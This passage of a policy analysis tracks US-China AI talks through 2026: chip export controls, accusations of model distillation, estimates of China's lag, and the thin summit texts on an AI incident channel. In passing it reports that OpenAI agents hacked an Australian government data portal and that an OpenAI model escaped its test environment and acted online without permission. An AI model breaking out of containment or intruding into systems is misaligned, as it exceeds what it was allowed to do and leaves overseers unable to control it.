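Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, told Mallaby that the comparison was not a good one. A bomb looks different from a power station, but the same AI model can do both harmless and harmful work, so it would be hard to define what a treaty prohibits. The ban on open weights would also face resistance in the United States, where McGuire expects industry lobbying and constitutional arguments about free speech.

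Mallaby called the chip controls "an act of aggression" that could not help a dialogue. According to Domino Theory, Paul Triolo objected to Anthropic's paper on similar grounds, writing that publicly describing Chinese progress as the product of theft, loopholes and authoritarian ambition would make technical talks on safety harder. They are probably right that such pressure causes resentment, but Beijing agreed to a dialogue in May with the controls still in place. Resentment could still spoil the talks, as it did in Geneva.

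### Chips for safety

American negotiators had rejected a trade of better chips for safety promises in 2024, and Singer still opposed it. Mallaby would not give up the chip controls for nothing, but he told The Wire China that loosening them might be a worthwhile "sweetener" if it secured an agreement. McGuire thinks this would make American security depend on China's goodwill.

The trade is hard to reverse, because China would still have the chips if it broke its promise a year later. McGuire said in the debate that a new export ban would take a few years to have its full effect. Rented computing power would be safer to offer, because an American cloud company could cut off a customer whose government had broken the agreement. But Chinese developers can use front companies to hide their identity, and Beijing may not want its AI industry to depend on a service that Washington can switch off.

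Beijing may also want chips less than either man assumes. The Trump administration had approved sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but not the most advanced, to ten Chinese companies. Brookings reported that by mid-May Nvidia had sold them none because Beijing objected. This is a problem for Mallaby, whose incentive works only if Beijing wants it, and for McGuire's claim that China uses safety talks to get American technology. China might still make large concessions for the newest chips or for chipmaking equipment.

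Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended the American lead in AI, telling CNBC during the summit that the conversation would have been different if China had held such a lead. The remark is plausible, but it offers little support for maximum pressure. The United States was also ahead in 2024, when the Geneva talks achieved little, and in 2025, when there were no talks. The difference in 2026 was Washington's interest in the subject after Mythos. Bessent didn't say that a larger lead would have produced better talks, and according to Domino Theory, he didn't specify what part export controls played in keeping the lead.

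### Accusations, a blocked purchase and unsold chips

The two governments were already combining talks with pressure before they met. On 23 April, the day before the US Treasury said AI would be on the summit agenda, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios sent federal agencies a memo about distillation. According to the Associated Press (2026), he accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to extract the abilities of leading American models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that they allegedly used proxy accounts to avoid detection. They could then put millions of questions to a model and train their own models on the answers.

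American companies had made similar complaints. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation in February, and Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*. A House committee had just advanced a bill to create a public list of offenders and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

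Axios described the accused as "China-backed", but the memo did not accuse Beijing of endorsing the campaigns, as the Los Angeles Times noted. That omission probably helped keep the summit on track. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun nevertheless called the claims "entirely baseless" and a smear on China's achievements (AFP, *China calls US accusations of AI technology theft 'baseless'*, 2026). A commentary from Fudan University described the memo as a sign of American unease about China's progress, especially its open models.

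The dispute escalated before Xi's visit to Washington in September. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the US cyber defence agency named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai in an advisory and said the distillation was "likely with Chinese government awareness". China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. It called the accusations groundless but also defended distillation as common practice, including among American companies. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) adds that the ministry saw no legal basis for the accusations. The two governments disagree about what the companies did and whether it would be wrong. Mallaby was unsure whether distillation counts as stealing.

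Distillation is a problem for McGuire's plan because it lets a follower benefit from the leader's progress. He acknowledged in the debate that distillation becomes more useful as American models improve. A follower still needs computing power for other parts of training, and it cannot query a model that the developer withholds. A 24-month lead would therefore require tighter limits on access to American models as well as chips.

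While the United States was trying to keep chips from reaching China, Beijing imposed controls of its own. China's top economic planning body blocked Meta's purchase of Manus after a regulatory review, although the startup was by then based in Singapore, according to the AFP report in The Standard. Manus has Chinese founders, and observers saw the decision as a sign of growing official oversight of Chinese AI.

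American chip policy was much less consistent than McGuire wanted. The Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and reversed the decision in July. In December it agreed to let China buy the stronger H200, and in January 2026 it approved limited exports. It had not loosened controls on the newer B30A by the summit. McGuire called the policy "incoherent". Washington never applied the maximum pressure he described, so the events of 2026 are not a direct test of it.

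### How far behind China was by December

The eight-month figure comes from CAISI (2026), which tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. CAISI combined results from 16 benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, science, reasoning and mathematics, using a statistical model to estimate each task's difficulty and each AI model's ability. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

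Each additional 200 points on CAISI's scale triples a model's odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek's model scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about twelve times as high. The tests DeepSeek chose made its model look only about two months behind. CAISI's set included private tests that developers could not have trained on.

Adding each estimated lag to April 2026 gives a forecast of when a Chinese developer would match the best American model of that month, if the lag stayed constant. McGuire also wrote that AI models were doubling in capability every four months, which gives a rough idea of how much further American models would have advanced by then.

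| Lag | Whose figure | China matches the April model | American gain by then, at McGuire's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Mallaby | October 2026 | About 3 times |
| 8 months | CAISI and McGuire | December 2026 | 4 times |
| 12 months | Anthropic, low end of its goal | April 2027 | 8 times |
| 18 months | McGuire, with tighter controls | October 2027 | About 23 times |
| 24 months | McGuire, with tighter controls | April 2028 | 64 times |

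The last column shows why McGuire thought a two-year lead would change Beijing's calculations, although nobody can measure capability precisely enough to say that one model is 64 times better than another. The dates show how long that lead would delay a Chinese Mythos. Maximum pressure would have added 10 to 16 months to the delay if it had taken effect at once. If chip controls take years to work, as McGuire said of a renewed export ban, China could have matched Mythos before they took effect.

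Chinese developers moved a little faster than the eight-month estimate implied. In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, which the blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, judged to be at least four months behind the best closed models and more likely six. He thought distillation from Claude had helped but was nowhere near the whole explanation.

On 23 October Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes as a further-trained version of Kimi K3. Moonshot made a large advance in about three months without training a new model from scratch. According to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), the new model scored 55 at launch on the main index run by the tester Artificial Analysis, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra at 53.

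The lead did not last, because American companies released stronger models in November. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a separate index designed for comparisons over time. When Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, the model matched a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. No open-weight model had beaten K3.1 Pro by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. K3.1 Pro then scored 337, against 368 for Fable 5.2.

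Raschka's dates also imply that K3.1 Pro outscored Claude Fable 5, the version of Mythos that Anthropic released to the public in June. So about seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos, a Chinese model that anyone could download had roughly reached Mythos's class in general ability.

Other estimates give a wider gap, partly because they cover different periods and tests.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
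|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models, on public and private tests | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and public closed models | About 3 months |

The measured gap depends on the type of test. *How far behind are open models?* found open models 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones, which developers can prepare for. A similar difference could raise Raschka's estimate from three months to about seven. He also counted only publicly available models, and the leading laboratories had stronger unreleased ones. The true gap in December was therefore probably longer than three months, but none of these estimates suggests that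 it was growing towards 18 months.

This weakens McGuire's forecast that the existing controls would widen the gap as models needed more chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. So far, that disadvantage has left Chinese developers only months behind. McGuire may still prove right in 2027 or 2028, and the gap might have been even smaller without the controls.

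It is harder to say whether China had matched Mythos at hacking. The Decoder reported in July that the British government's testers had found Kimi K3's cyber capabilities to be far behind the frontier. But in August, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 at finding known flaws.

Moonshot's K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 per cent on a test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in a controlled environment, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. A similar version without the company's safety measures scored 90.5 per cent. The Next Web put the predecessor's score at 33 per cent. The benchmark is Moonshot's own, so these scores are not directly comparable with the British institute's results for Mythos.

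Moonshot had lowered the score deliberately by removing hacking material from the training data and practice environments. It said it did not want to publish weights that would extend the "absolute frontier of cyber capability". A week earlier the Chinese government had proposed its export restrictions on AI hacking tools.

Mallaby predicted in May that China would restrict Mythos-type technology for its own reasons once it had it, perhaps within six months. That forecast has held up better than the idea that China would accept limits only when it was far behind, since the restraint came as the gap was closing. But China made these decisions itself and can reverse them, whereas McGuire was writing about binding agreements. The filtering also lowered the model's score by only about a tenth, and the version Moonshot published still scored more than twice as high on the test as its predecessor.

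## What the two governments adopted by December 2026

By early December 2026, the United States and China had held one confirmed round of official talks on AI and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. None of this limits the models either country may build, and the published texts on AI are a few sentences long.

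### From Beijing to New York

Bessent had promised something more specific in May. According to AI Safety in China, he named the coming talks on "AI protocols", trade and investment as the summit's three most important achievements. He said the AI talks would aim to stop powerful models from reaching non-state actors. China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the presidents had agreed to a dialogue between their governments, but gave no details of its content.

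Bessent thought the talks could start within four to eight weeks, which meant mid-July at the latest. Beijing had not confirmed that timetable, and the first round took place around 20 September, more than two months late. The Board of Trade, another product of the May summit, also started late, holding its first meeting on 13 November, as Michelle Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

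Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's offices in New York. He Lifeng is much more senior than Liao Min, the vice finance minister whom China had reportedly suggested in May. Lonergan (2026) writes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that US officials proposed a dialogue through which the two countries would notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security.

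China's commerce ministry called the New York meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' "economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Diplomats had led the Chinese side in Geneva in 2024, but trade officials now handled AI and discussed it in the same round as tariff cuts and an extension of the trade truce. That will make it harder to keep export controls separate from the safety talks, as Kimmel had suggested.

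### The texts of September

Xi then went to Washington for a state visit. Late on 25 September the White House published its list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's State Council published its own the next day. ChinaTechNews quotes the passages on AI from both lists.

| Subject | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
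| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next round | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreement to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreement to establish one for "AI incidents" |

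SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use that term, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), but the Chinese text still uses "AI". Otherwise the two versions differ very little.

Neither text defines an incident, names the officials who would send and receive messages, or requires companies to report accidents to their own governments. The investor Stephen Wu, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether an incident meant a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. OpenAI's agents had recently hacked into an Australian government data portal. If the portal had been Chinese, American officials would have found no guidance in the September texts on whether to contact Beijing.

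Bessent later said that either side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. But on 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the governments still had not publicly said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

The AI clauses also leave out non-state actors, the subject of the protocol Bessent promised. The closest official wording is in the Chinese account of the leaders' meeting, which Lonergan quotes. According to that account, the two countries can "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" and people must keep AI under their control.

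American companies accepted some new commitments through a voluntary accord with the Trump administration. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists milestones that the White House announced on 3 December. The signatories, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. They also promised controls to keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. Such controls might help a company notice an escaped agent sooner, but the listed milestones do not include telling the government about one.

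### Trump's objections to cooperation

Trump argued against working with China almost as soon as the texts were released. On 26 September he told reporters, "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot" (ChinaTechNews, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). He added that a country in the lead does not "open it up", compared fears about AI to climate change and other supposed hoaxes, and said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

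On 29 September Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would hurt American companies (KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*). The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that he refused again on 2 October. It also reported the announcement of the companies' accord.

These remarks don't strictly contradict the September agreement. Warning Beijing about an escaped agent would not combine the two countries' AI programmes or give away much of the American lead. But an official deciding quickly whether to send such a warning will know what the president has said about cooperation, and may hesitate.

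### November in Shenzhen

On 10 November, Bessent described his plans for the next round to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) lists three subjects: evaluating advanced models before release, preserving human control, and a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. The first resembled Singer's May proposal. Bessent did not say whether the channel agreed in September was working.

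Six days later, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, one of the loopholes McGuire had wanted closed. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Bessent's department was therefore preparing safety talks and tightening chip controls in the same month. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the rule, but Xi still met Trump on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen.

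The meeting lasted about an hour. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The same day, Trump told APEC leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", though he conceded that AI had "some bad elements" (Hürriyet Daily News, *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*, 2026).

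On 20 November, Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. His words, as printed in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, can be read two ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement. An air-defence system that fires automatically at an incoming missile would break the first rule but perhaps not the second.

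Either version covers much more than the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. Both governments published the Lima statement, but the new understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xi's published remarks about human control do not mention the military. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

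Trump told reporters that day that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Less than eight weeks earlier, he had rejected working with Xi on governing AI. He did not describe the guardrails or say when the two sides would negotiate them, so it is hard to tell whether his policy had changed.

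It is also unclear whether the planned November round took place. The Taiwanese news site UDN, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gave the date as 27 November and said the two sides were preparing the talks through their trade mechanism, but it named no source. In a Caixin opinion article of 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri still described the round as due that month. Abiri wanted the governments to discuss next what developers must do before releasing a system, which the September texts do not address. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

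### Whether more was possible

In *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, Jeffrey Prescott (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment regards the Washington summit as a missed chance. He contrasts the lavish state dinner, which AI executives attended, with what their companies disclosed that week. OpenAI had paused training its most capable models after one escaped its test environment and acted on the internet without permission. AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of cases of unexpected behaviour by their models. Prescott thinks some understanding between the two countries, even one that each carried out separately, could have reduced the danger.

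He doubts that the incident channel amounts to much. He writes that it might simply mean Bessent and He would answer each other's calls, or it might be a more formal system that, according to Wired, had neither Trump's approval nor China's explicit consent. The Chinese text of 26 September partly resolves the second doubt, since it shows that Beijing did agree to a channel. But it doesn't rule out an informal arrangement between Bessent and He, which could end when either leaves office.

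Prescott is more convincing about the danger than about the missed opportunity. Trump missed one only if Xi was willing to accept more, and Prescott offers little evidence that Xi was. Prescott quotes Trump's claim after the meetings that China also wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Trump is an unreliable source on Chinese policy, but if he was right, Beijing was no more willing than Washington to go further.

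McGuire thought the limited results might already be close to the most the relationship allowed, VOA reports. This fits his argument that only a much bigger American lead would change Chinese policy. The understanding on military AI, if Bessent described it correctly, is slight evidence against him, because the two leaders went further within two months without any sign that the American lead had grown. The evidence is only slight because an unwritten promise is easy to make and neither government has said that it gave up a planned weapon.

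Kyle Chan told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more freedom to approve talks on AI. In September, Trump had cited the same lead as his reason not to cooperate.

Lonergan argues that people should judge the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, because they include no verification or enforcement and leave the balance of AI power unchanged. She avoids the question of what else the leaders might have achieved. Her standard seems the fairest, since most of the May proposals asked for measures of this kind. It is still demanding, because an incident channel builds little confidence until officials on both sides know how to use it and expect an answer.

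In the table below, "adopted" means that both governments agreed to a step and began it. "Partly adopted" means that they agreed only in principle, that they carried out only part of the proposal, or that only one of them described the result. A match does not show that the analysts influenced either government.

| Proposal in May 2026 | Who made it | Status by early December | Official action |
|---|---|---|---|
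| A government dialogue that negotiates no specific outcomes | MacCarthy and Schonander | Adopted | The first round took place in New York in September |
| A way to communicate about AI incidents | Chan, Xiao and Kwan Yee Ng | Partly adopted | Both governments agreed to a channel, but its operation is unconfirmed and neither text includes Ng's no-blame rule |
| Talks on testing models for extreme risks, without easing chip controls in return | Singer | Partly adopted | Bessent planned an exchange on testing for November, but it is unclear whether it took place |
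| A structured dialogue on loss of control | Kelly and colleagues | Partly adopted | Bessent put human control on the agenda of the general AI dialogue |
| Wider and more detailed commitments to human control of nuclear weapons | Sun | Partly adopted | Bessent reported an unwritten understanding on major military operations |
| A dialogue on safety alone, with tighter chip controls | McGuire | Partly adopted | Washington restricted remote access to chips, but the dialogue is part of the trade talks |
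| A protocol to keep powerful models from non-state actors | Bessent | Not adopted | Neither September text on the dialogue and channel mentions non-state actors |
| Nonbinding guidelines for AI | Chan | Not adopted | Trump announced "joint guardrails" without any content |
| Crisis exercises | Xiao | Not adopted | Neither September text on AI mentions them |
| Exchanges within a global framework open to developing countries | Cai | Not adopted | The dialogue and channel involve only the two countries |
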